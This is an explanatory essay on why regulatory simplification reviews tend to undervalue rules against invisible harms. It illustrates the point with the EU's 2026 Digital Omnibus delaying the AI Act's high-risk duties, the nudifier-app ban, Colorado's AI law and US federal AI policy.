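# Why safety rules that prevent invisible harms are vulnerable in simplification reviews

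## What a simplification review asks, and which harms it cannot see

In a simplification review, or deregulatory review, a government re-examines its existing rules to cut their cost or number. The details differ from country to country, but officials generally ask what each rule costs, what good it does, and whether something cheaper would do the job. The good is sometimes easy to measure. If a law entitles passengers to a refund when an airline cancels a flight, someone can add up the refunds. The benefit of a rule that prevents harm is harder to measure, because it consists of fires, bank failures or cancer cases that did not happen, and no office collects figures on those.

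The people who benefit cannot help much either. In *The public health discipline after Covid-19*, Leeder notes that grateful patients leave champagne on their surgeons' doorsteps at Christmas, but nobody brings champagne to the public health workers who have prevented deaths on the roads, because the people they saved do not know they were saved. A harm is invisible in this sense when preventing it leaves no trace a reviewer can point to.

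Do simplification reviews tend to weaken rules that prevent invisible harm, or do they mostly remove rules that prevented little? And how do the new duties on artificial intelligence fare in these reviews, given that lawmakers wrote many of them before the harms had appeared at scale?

### The forms a review takes

*Regulatory Reform* (Dudley and Ellig, 2025) traces how American regulation changed from the 1970s. Congress, the courts and several presidents removed much "economic" regulation, which controlled prices and market entry in industries such as airlines, trucking and railways. Over the same years, newer "social" rules emerged to protect health, safety and the environment. The argument for outright abolition did not apply to these rules, because pollution does not go away when firms compete harder. Presidents instead required agencies to analyse major new rules before issuing them.

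That kind of analysis is called an impact assessment. It estimates the costs and benefits of a legal change before anyone formally proposes it. In the EU, the requirement is in the Better Regulation Guidelines of the European Commission, which drafts EU law. According to EPICENTER's *Speed Over Substance* (2026), the guidelines also cover consultation, scrutiny of the drafts and later evaluation.

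A retrospective review is an assessment of what a rule cost and achieved, made after it has been in force. Dudley and Ellig find that such reviews are much less common than impact assessments, and that officials have mostly used them to look for burdensome or underperforming rules to revise or rescind. That is a narrower task than finding out what a rule did. A fitness check is the EU's version for a group of related laws. Officials look for overlaps and contradictions between the laws as well as their costs and results.

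A regulatory budget caps the cost or number of rules. In 2017 President Trump ordered US agencies to cut two existing rules for each new one and to offset the new one's cost. Officials working under a cap can still try to cut only rules whose costs exceed their benefits, but they have to find some rules to cut. A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it, so whoever wants to keep the law has to make the case for it. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) promises more of these clauses "where appropriate", to stop irrelevant laws from staying in force.

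The European Commission's main instrument for simplification has been the omnibus, a single proposal that amends several EU laws at once. In its 2025 overview report on simplification, the Commission called a simpler and faster Europe a top priority for its 2024–2029 term. By November 2026 it had proposed 12 omnibuses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026). It estimated that these and its other simplification initiatives could save more than €22 billion a year. The Commission has also promised to go through 12 areas of law, including digital law, in 2026 and 2027, in what it calls a "deep cleaning".

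The Commission can propose an omnibus before the evidence for it is ready. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* reported that the Commission had skipped parts of its own Better Regulation rules on three urgent proposals, including the first omnibus, which dealt with companies' sustainability duties. The Commission's rulebook of April 2026, partly a reply to this finding, promises impact assessments for more proposals. For exceptionally urgent ones, it requires at least a written analysis, including costs and benefits, no later than three months after the Commission adopts the proposal. A critical post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the reform lowers the standard to match what the Commission was already doing. The European Ombudsman's *Urgent decision-making procedures need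 further monitoring, says Ombudswoman* (2026) was milder, calling the response constructive but too general to judge. An analysis published up to three months after adoption can still inform the Parliament and member states, who have yet to vote, but it can hardly have shaped the proposal.

### What would have happened otherwise

To work out what a rule achieved, a reviewer has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Economists who studied American air fares in the 1970s could observe the counterfactual almost directly, because a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares on flights between states but not on flights within a single state. Flights within a state were much cheaper, and the difference showed roughly what the control was costing. Dudley and Ellig cite one estimate that passengers saved about $12.4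 billion a year, in 1993 dollars, after the control ended.

Safety rules seldom allow such a convenient comparison, because they tend to apply everywhere at once and the event they guard against may be uncommon even without a rule. Reviewers therefore rely on estimates, which can be too high or too low. The White House office that checks US regulations once compared earlier forecasts with later findings for 47 rules. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs had been about right in 11 cases, too high in 22 and too low in 14.

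The difficulty is worst for a precautionary obligation, a duty that lawmakers impose before anyone has observed the harm at scale. Seat-belt laws followed decades of road deaths that the police had counted, so a reviewer could at least compare the years before the law with the years after. The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts strict duties on any high-risk AI system, a category that includes software for sorting job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component of a product. Its drafters had some known cases of harm but nothing like the road statistics, so a reviewer has much less earlier data to compare with.

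### Four kinds of invisible harm

Many preventable harms are easy to see. If a city removes the traffic lights from a busy junction, it will see the harm within weeks. Four kinds of harm are harder to see, and real hazards often involve more than one of them.

Rare catastrophes are the most obvious harms that a simplification review cannot see. An office building can have fire doors for fifty years and never have a fire. The doors are heavy and get in the way of trolleys, and a tenant who wanted to know what they had achieved would find nothing to count. Fifty years without a fire would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance of a fire was one in a hundred or one in a thousand. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, notes that the captain of the Titanic gets the blame for hitting the iceberg but would have received little credit for missing it.

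Interest in preventing a catastrophe fades even after one has happened. Heerma van Voss (2023), in *The Prevention Cycle*, cites surveys from New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. In 2006, 30% of residents put flood prevention among their two main priorities for rebuilding. In 2008, only 2% of voters ranked preventive measures as their top concern. An issue can more easily be one of two priorities than the single top concern, so the real drop was probably smaller than the figures suggest, but this difference is unlikely to explain all of it.

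Delayed harm appears long after its cause. A factory worker who leaves off ear protection hears well at the end of the shift and goes deaf twenty years later. A reviewer who examines the noise rules after five years will find the cost of the earmuffs in the accounts, but almost none of the deafness they prevent would have appeared by then. Galea (2021), in *The challenge of slow-burning threats*, describes the same problem with climate change, whose effects built up so gradually that until recently it was difficult to rally support for addressing them.

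Some harm is spread thinly over many people. Bakers who put a little too much salt in bread raise each customer's blood pressure imperceptibly, but the effect across a country can be large. Data from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease, imply that lowering a whole population's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure, though nobody could identify the people who would have died.

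Finally, some harms cannot be traced to a cause. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Some people get lung cancer and others do not, but researchers who looked only at that population would never identify smoking as a cause, because it does not differ between the two groups. They would need a second population that smoked less. Real smoking is easier to study because people smoke different amounts, but its apparent importance still depends on the measure used. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

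Hiring software can cause harm that is both small for each person and hard to trace. If a system slightly marks down applicants from one group, each of them has a little less chance of getting each job. An applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether the software, a human reader or a better candidate was the reason.

### Four explanations of a quiet record

A quiet record is a period in which a rule was in force, at least on paper, and no serious incident occurred. It is often a reviewer's main evidence. Suppose a town requires a fence around every garden pond, and after ten years without a child drowning, a councillor proposes to scrap the rule. Four explanations fit the record.

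- The rule works. Toddlers walk up to the fences and turn back. Repeal would lead to drownings, though possibly not for several years.
- The hazard was never there. The ponds are ankle-deep and no small children live nearby. The owners have been paying for nothing, and the councillor is right.
- Harm occurs unseen. The town counts only deaths, and children who survive a near-drowning with brain damage appear in hospital files that the council never reads. The fences may be too low, in which case the town needs a stricter rule.
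- The rule is not yet in force, or people do not obey it. Half the owners never built a fence, or the council passed the rule and then postponed its start, as the EU has done with the AI Act's high-risk duties. The quiet owes nothing to the rule.

The councillor can learn most from an unenforced rule, because ten years of unfenced ponds show what happens without fences. If the town would have noticed a drowning and there were none, either the hazard is smaller than people feared or the town has been lucky. Luck is a serious possibility when a hazard is rare, and it can be true alongside any of the four.

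The record alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they all result in zero recorded incidents. Someone has to measure the ponds, inspect the fences, read the hospital files, or find a similar town that never had the rule. A reviewer who infers from zero incidents that the rule has no evident benefit is assuming that the hazard was never there, and a defender who infers that the rule works is also making an assumption, with no better evidence.

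### The preparedness paradox and Rose's prevention paradox

The reviewer's mistake is a common one, known as the preparedness paradox. When precautions prevent a disaster, its absence makes the danger look exaggerated and the precautions unnecessary. Marginal Revolution reports that a critic cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never happened. It never happened partly because governments acted on the warnings and phased out the chemicals responsible under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

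Heerma van Voss offers the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic as another case, since parliaments criticised governments for overreacting once the threat had passed. This example is weaker because the virus did spread around the world and was milder than planners had feared, so some of the criticism may have been fair. The paradox describes an error people can make about a precaution that worked. It doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular precaution did work, and people can use it just as easily to defend a useless rule.

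People often confuse this problem with the prevention paradox, which the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981: a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. On any given trip, for example, nearly everyone who wears a seat belt would have arrived safely without it. The paradox arises because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In one set of figures Rose used, mothers under 30 had the lowest chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 51% of all such babies because they had 78% of all births. The University of Cambridge's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes such a policy as brilliant for the population but only marginally useful to any individual in it.

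During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used "prevention paradox" to mean that the public had begun to doubt the restrictions because the predicted deaths had not come. That is the preparedness paradox, and it depends on people misreading the evidence. Rose's prevention paradox would hold even if everyone knew the exact figures and agreed that the measure worked.

The preparedness paradox and Rose's prevention paradox can both hurt a rule under review. The first affects how people interpret a record with few incidents. The second affects who defends the rule, since each person it protects gains too little to write to a ministry about, while each firm that pays for it knows what it costs. When the European Commission asked for views on its better regulation reform, it received 288 submissions. Business associations sent 100 and companies sent 22. NGOs, some of which speak for people with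 small stakes, sent 65, and individual EU citizens sent 29.

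## What reviews have done to AI safety obligations since 2025

The EU's AI Act came up for simplification before most of it had begun to apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, followed that August. The strict duties on high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and a year later for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

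### The Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared on 19 November. It made the start date of the high-risk duties depend on when the tools firms need to comply became available. The duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were available, and to products after twelve months. Without that confirmation, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission also proposed to relieve companies of their duties to train staff and to register certain systems.

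In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament both rejected the conditional start and asked for fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They settled on the latest start dates the Commission had proposed, which gave companies certainty but removed any chance of the duties starting earlier.

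Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The Official Journal published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun.

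The two members who had steered the omnibus through Parliament described it differently. In the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right EPP spoke of "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group said that they had preserved the act's architecture and strengthened protections where possible. Both descriptions are partly right, because the omnibus treated some duties quite differently from others.

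| Duty | Before the omnibus | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | From 2 August 2026 | Once tools are ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI built into products | From 2 August 2027 | Once tools are ready, 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | No duty on firms | Firms must take measures to support it |
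| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Public entry | No entry | Public entry with two items fewer |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties of the AI Act | No change | Equivalent duties under machinery law |
| General-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025 | No change to the duties | No change to the duties |
| "Nudifier" apps | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

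### What became of each duty

For some systems the delay will be permanent. A provider that puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, but moving the start date also moves the cut-off. A program for screening job applicants that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the duties indefinitely, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, argues in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early. How much it matters will depend on what regulators count as a significant change, since most software is updated often.

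From February 2025, the AI literacy duty required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission proposed removing this duty and having governments encourage training instead. Parliament objected, and the final text obliges companies to "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Law firms disagree on how much of the duty remains. Cuatrecasas writes that the law maintains it in a revised form, whereas Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) finds that it is no longer strictly mandatory. It would be hard to fine a company that had held one short training session.

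The registration duty covers systems that work in a high-risk area, such as recruitment, but that their providers have judged not to be high-risk, for example because they only do a narrow preparatory task. The original Act required providers to enter these systems in a public EU database. The Commission proposed deleting this requirement, which would have left only an internal document that authorities could request if they knew the system existed. After protests from civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities, the legislators kept the public entry but cut two items from it, which EDRi identifies as the countries where the system is on sale and the provider's reasons for considering it exempt. The entry must still name the legal condition the provider relies on, but outsiders cannot see why the provider thinks the system meets it.

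The registration duty also matters for later reviews, because a reviewer who wants to know whether self-exempted systems have caused harm must first find out which systems those are. Deleting the database entries would have saved companies some paperwork but removed part of the evidence for judging the Act.

Under the omnibus, AI that serves as a safety component of a machine no longer has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, and these must give a consistent level of protection. Parliament had wanted to do the same for the other product laws listed in the AI Act, but the final text does so only for machinery. EDRi doubts that the result will be equivalent, because machinery law deals with physical safety and has little to do with how a system monitors workers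 or sets their pace. Nobody can check whether it is equivalent until the Commission has written the requirements.

One change could make invisible harm easier to find. Companies that want to test whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group generally need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias, and the omnibus extends this permission to other developers and to the companies that use the systems. The Commission wanted to allow it where "necessary", but the legislators restored the test of "strictly necessary". EDRi worries that using sensitive data will become routine in AI development. The companies that gained the permission do not have to test for bias, so those with the most biased systems may choose not to.

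The reviews left the substance of the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. These duties include extra obligations for the most powerful models, those that may pose "systemic risk", so they cover some of the rarest and least tested hazards in the Act. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2025) had wanted the Commission to raise the computing threshold for this category, which would have freed some models from the extra obligations, but the threshold did not change. If simplification reviews simply cut the rules with the least visible benefits, these duties should have been among the first removed.

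### The reason lawmakers gave for the delay

The Commission and the legislators justified changing the high-risk duties by arguing that companies could not reasonably comply yet. They did not argue that high-risk AI had turned out to be safe. The duties had never applied, so there was no record of how they worked for a reviewer to misread as proof that they were useless.

The main problem was the lack of harmonised standards, which are technical documents that translate a law's general requirements into specific tests and procedures. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Without one, each company has to decide for itself what counts as, for example, adequate human oversight of a hiring program, and the regulator may disagree. The European standards bodies were late, and many national governments had missed the August 2025 deadline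 for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, said in Euronews's *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that the system "cannot fully function" until those authorities exist. In the regulation's preamble, the legislators say that these delays threatened to raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

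The treatment of general-purpose models gives this explanation some support. Their makers already had a code of practice to follow, and the Commission left their duties in place. The delay may also have reduced protection less than one would expect from its length, since a duty that nobody was ready to supervise would have protected fewer people than intended.

But missing standards explain only part of the omnibus. Companies don't need a technical standard to train their staff or fill in a database entry, yet the Commission proposed lifting both duties on grounds of cost. The AI literacy duty, which covers staff training, was the largest item in the Commission's savings estimate, and the legislators justify softening it with companies' experience and data on the burden. They cite no evidence on whether trained staff had made fewer mistakes with AI, although the duty had applied for more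 than a year. This is the closest the omnibus comes to the pattern in which reviewers can see a rule's costs but not the harms it prevents.

The Commission also cited a shortage of independent assessors. Among the stand-alone systems, this could affect only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, because no others can require an outside assessment. Makers of hiring software, for example, would have assessed their own products anyway, though they still lacked the standards and, in many countries, a regulator to turn to.

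The Commission made no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Maria Niestadt, of the Parliament's research service, points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it can choose between alternatives, and that some stakeholders disputed the Commission's argument. The negotiations support these stakeholders, because the legislators chose between a fixed and a conditional start and, for the duty to mark AI-generated content, considered grace periods of six and three months before agreeing on four.

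The explanatory memorandum estimates the savings but not the harm that might occur during the delay. The Commission expects no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal does not alter which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them. But the proposal does change when the requirements start, and an applicant rejected by biased software in the spring of 2027 is not protected by a requirement that starts in December. The number of such applicants might be small, and an estimate would have been rough, but the Commission gave rough estimates of the savings.

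The official record shows a procedure that required an estimate of companies' costs but not of the harm. It does not show lawmakers dismissing a hazard because nothing had happened. We cannot know from these duties alone whether a wave of documented injuries from hiring or credit software would have changed the outcome, but the same law offers one comparison.

### The ban on nudifier apps

Nudifier apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude or sexual image of the person in it. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not mention them. In the following weeks, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale, and the images spread on the social network X. By March 2026 both the Council and Parliament had added a ban on nudifier apps to their negotiating positions. Ana Pisonero Hernández of the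 news service Agence Europe reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the ban came "in the wake of the scandal involving Grok".

The ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies may not offer a system in the EU if its purpose is to make such images. They also may not offer a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to make them. The second part is preventive, since a company has to build the safeguards even if no one has abused its product yet.

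A harm that anyone could see on a screen led to a new obligation within a year, in a law meant to reduce obligations. The same law postponed the high-risk duties, which cover less visible harms, such as those that hiring software may do to applicants who never learn why they were rejected. Visibility probably explains much of the different treatment, but the ban was also easier to adopt for other reasons. It needs no new technical standard, it burdens few legitimate businesses, and much of the conduct was already a crime. It also had hardly any political opponents. Even the Greens and the Left, who thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, welcomed it.

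Legislators hurried as much to add an obligation as to delay one. The AI Act has a procedure for extending its list of banned practices, under which the Commission reviews the list every year. EDRi regards the harm targeted by the new ban as real and severe, but complains that legislators bypassed this procedure and the public consultation it allows for, and that a loosely drafted ban could catch lawful material. It also sees a "selective recognition of harms". Emotion recognition tools, for example, remain legal in policing and migration control, where the people affected get much less press attention.

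### EDRi's objection and Raposo's

EDRi published its paper in June 2026 with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, and urged members of Parliament to vote against the omnibus. The groups' main objection is that the EU cut back safeguards before anyone had tried them. If standards and authorities were late, they argue, the EU should have funded the authorities and published guidance instead of changing the law. They also fear companies have now learned that the period between a law's adoption and its start date is a good time to attack it, and they expect the same to happen to other digital laws.

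The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act's faults lie in its design. One set of standards is supposed to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, but a standard that works for one may be close to meaningless for another. Qualified assessors are scarce, and the law does not clearly divide responsibilities among the several authorities involved. A company that could not comply in August 2026 because a standard was missing may be in the same position when the new date arrives. On this view, complicated rules also protect people poorly, because they favour the firms that can afford the most lawyers.

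Both EDRi and Raposo think the delay leaves the underlying problem unsolved, and both doubt that it gives companies legal certainty. They disagree about what should have happened instead. EDRi wanted to keep the original duties and provide better support, while Raposo wanted better duties. There is no evidence yet of how the high-risk duties work in practice, so EDRi cannot show what protection Europeans have lost, and those who say the loss is small cannot show that either.

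Raposo makes an exception for the nudifier ban, praising it as a case where lawmakers found "a specific, demonstrable problem" and fixed it. Waiting for such a problem before legislating is sensible for many kinds of law, but doing so for all of them would rule out most precautionary obligations.

### The United States

The US federal government had fewer AI duties to simplify, and it removed the main ones faster. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Officials did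 not have to find out what harm a measure might have prevented.

Federal efforts then turned to the states, which had begun to pass their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too onerous. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state rules but leave child safety laws in place. As with the nudifier ban, protections for an identifiable and sympathetic group fared better than rules against more diffuse harm.

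The December order singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI used for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, did not discriminate. Companies also had to assess the effects of their systems in advance. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in its 2026 session it replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on telling people when AI has played a part in a decision about them. The original duties never applied, so Colorado, like the EU with its high-risk duties, has no evidence of what they would have achieved or cost.

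Some lawmakers have moved to strengthen obligations instead. California adopted SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, in September 2025, and members of Congress have since proposed stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

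The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three was law as of 4 December 2026. Judging by Colorado and the EU, if one passes, it will be easiest to postpone in the months before its duties begin.

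### The reviews still to come

The Commission regards the digital omnibus package as only a first step. The second is the Digital Fitness Check, which, according to Niestadt, will focus on the cumulative impact of the EU's digital laws. The public consultation closed on 11 March 2026, while legislators were still negotiating over the AI Act. A review of cumulative impact can find real waste, such as two laws that require the same report in different formats, but it is less suited to finding what a single duty prevents. If the Commission draws its conclusions before December 2027, it will have no results from the high-risk duties to consider.

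The AI Act also requires the Commission to evaluate it by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The omnibus delayed the duties but kept that date. Under the original timetable, the evaluators would have had three years of experience with stand-alone systems and two with products. They will now have twenty months with stand-alone systems and twelve with products, and data from the last few months will come too late to be analysed before the deadline. The evidence will also exclude systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers have since changed them significantly. Those used by public authorities will have until 2030 to comply.

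The evaluators will therefore see what companies spent preparing for the Act, but very little of what the Act did for job applicants, borrowers or patients. They could still learn something by comparing similar systems launched just before and just after the start date, but only if somebody starts collecting data on both groups before December 2027.

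## The case for making every rule show its benefits

People who want to cut rules can accept that prevention is hard to see and still argue that, because every rule costs somebody money, whoever wants to keep one should be able to state its benefits. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell a rule that prevents disasters from one that only produces paperwork.

### Rules accumulate, and agencies seldom check them

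Governments add rules more readily than they remove them. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the US government's rules in force, had 168,159 pages in 2011, three times as many as in 1970, according to *Regulatory policy* (Lutter, 2013). EPICENTER reports that EU law had about eight times as many words in 2024 as in 1994. These counts show how much there is to check, but they are a poor measure of the burden. Lutter points out that deleting old rules on buggy whips would shorten the code without saving anyone money.

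Critics of regulation can point to rules that failed when someone checked them. Economists found that the old controls on prices and market entry tended to keep prices high, which benefited the firms. Dudley and Ellig report that average rail freight rates fell 46% after inflation between 1982 and 1996, and that deregulation caused at least a third of the fall. But when California restructured its electricity market, prices spiked and utilities went bankrupt.

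Nobody knows how many safety rules would fail a similar check. Lutter searched for US federal rules for which later studies had estimated both the costs and the benefits, or something close to benefits, such as injuries avoided. The search found five, all from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covering bumpers, air bags, head restraints, crash protection and an extra brake light.

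Lutter's search also weakens the White House comparison of forecasts and results for 47 rules, because many of the studies behind it did not measure benefits. Pesticide restrictions were the largest group, and the studies of pesticide bans mostly estimated the extra cost per acre, not the effects on health.

A proper review can find that a rule is worth having even if the forecast behind it was badly wrong. In 1983 NHTSA required a third brake light, mounted high on the back of cars. Trials had suggested that it would reduce the relevant injuries and damage by 33%. The agency later compared police crash reports for cars built just before and just after the change, and found a reduction of less than 5%. It had also underestimated the cost, but the net benefits were still large.

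### Why so few reviews exist

NHTSA is unusual in being able to compare crashes with and without a safety feature. For years after a rule takes effect, new cars with the feature share the roads with nearly identical older cars without it, and the police record the crashes of both. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has no such control group, because everyone in a city breathes the same air and many things affect its quality. EPA analysts have to use models to get from lower emissions to cleaner air and from cleaner air to better health, so even their retrospective estimates are partly forecasts.

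The law can also discourage reviews. It bars the EPA from considering cost when setting national air quality standards. But Lutter doubts that this fully explains the lack of careful reviews, because the EPA is allowed to weigh costs and benefits for pesticides and still doesn't routinely review those rules carefully.

Officials also have little to gain from reviewing old rules. Political leaders spend a few years at an agency and want analysis that helps them make new policy, whereas a study of an old rule costs money and may embarrass someone. Dudley and Ellig note that if an agency never reviews a rule, it stays in place. Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule have less reason to fight it. A US law requires agencies to re-examine rules that burden small firms, but one EPA review of standards for waste treatment plants under that law took ten years and changed nothing, perhaps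 because nobody commented.

The five rules that Lutter found all deal with car crashes, which the police count. If every rule had to show its benefits in this way, rules against visible harm would pass most easily. Reviewers can answer that agencies should create the missing comparisons, for example by starting a rule in some regions before others, as Dudley and Ellig suggest. Lutter considers randomly assigning factories to real or "placebo" pollution controls, but notes that neighbours of the placebo factories would object and that factories would lobby to join that group. The EU will create such a comparison by accident, because hiring software already on sale when its high-risk duties begin is exempt, but nobody records unfair rejections the way the police record crashes.

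### Money and skill that could prevent other harm

Complying with safety rules reduces people's incomes, and people with higher incomes tend to live longer, partly because they can afford safer cars and better medical care. A very expensive rule could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. In *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation*, Abdukadirov (2013) reports Ralph Keeney's estimate that this happens once a rule costs more than $17 million to $21 million per life saved, in 2012 dollars. Other estimates of the threshold start at $6.5 million. An EPA ban on asbestos products would have cost up to $70 million per life saved. Lutter cites a study of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, in which the median cost was $5 billion per cancer case averted.

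The thresholds are uncertain because illness also makes people poorer, so the link between income and health runs both ways, and because compliance spending becomes income for somebody else. The Superfund figure leaves out illnesses other than cancer and the value of cleaner water. Still, $5 billion per case is so high that including these benefits may not justify the programme, and a separate preliminary study found that people living near the sites gained little relative to the cost.

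In AI, the scarcest resource may be skilled people. A company has only so many engineers who understand how its models fail, and filling in forms takes them away from testing. The effect depends on the rule, since duplicate paperwork can only reduce the time spent on testing, while a rule that requires companies to test their models may increase it.

### Precautions that create new risks

A risk trade-off occurs when a measure against one danger increases another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government tightened airport security. The extra hassle led about 6% of passengers to drive instead of fly, and driving is roughly nine times as deadly per mile. Abdukadirov cites an estimate that this caused more than 100 road deaths in the last quarter of 2002 alone. These deaths were an invisible harm, because police reports would not have listed airport queues as a cause and economists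 could infer the deaths only from statistics. Since precautions can also cause invisible harm, such harm is not always an argument for more precaution.

Air bags killed some children, a side effect that was easier to see. NHTSA's 1984 rule let carmakers choose between air bags and automatic seat belts. In adopting it, the agency relied on crash tests with dummies the size of an adult man. Later research found that air bags reduced deaths among adults by 24% but increased them by 34% among children under ten. By 1996 air bags had saved at least 1,664 people and killed at least 32 children. The agency kept the requirement and allowed gentler air bags.

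Advice can also backfire. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration told pregnant women and young children to avoid fish with high levels of mercury. Many of them ate less fish of every kind, and so got less of the nutrients that children need for healthy development.

Abdukadirov acknowledges that no study has measured how often regulators face such trade-offs, so a list of bad cases cannot show that the typical safety rule does more harm than good. Rules can also have good side effects, which agencies already count because they strengthen the case for a rule. Agencies have much less reason to look for the bad ones.

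### The tiger-repellent objection

The absence of a harm does not by itself show that a rule prevents it. In an old joke, a man on a train throws powder out of the window to keep tigers away. When another passenger says there are no tigers within a thousand miles, the man takes this as proof that the powder works.

If the absence of accidents always counts as proof that a rule works, no evidence can ever justify removing a useless rule, because its supporters could respond even to an accident by asking for a stricter one. Some laws come close to this by design. The US Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to review its standards at least every six years, but each revision must maintain or increase the protection of health. A study showing that a limit is needlessly strict therefore could not legally be used to loosen it.

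The objection is right that a quiet record proves nothing by itself. But the other passenger in the joke can doubt the powder without watching it work, because he already knows where tigers live. He could also test the powder on tigers at a zoo. People can likewise test a rule against a rare disaster without waiting for the disaster. The town with the garden ponds, for example, could measure the ponds and inspect the fences. Defenders of a preventive rule should be able to say which findings would persuade them to give it up. If they cannot name any, a reviewer has good reason to be suspicious.

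The same applies to a repeal. If a government drops a rule that protects against an event that occurs once in fifty years, five years without one do not show that the repeal was right.

### The demand for evidence on SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that kills many people. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the trade association NetChoice and its allies, called these harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That described the record fairly, but the same objection applies to any precautionary obligation. The letter also cited research concluding that language models cannot "acquire new skills", which now looks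 wrong.

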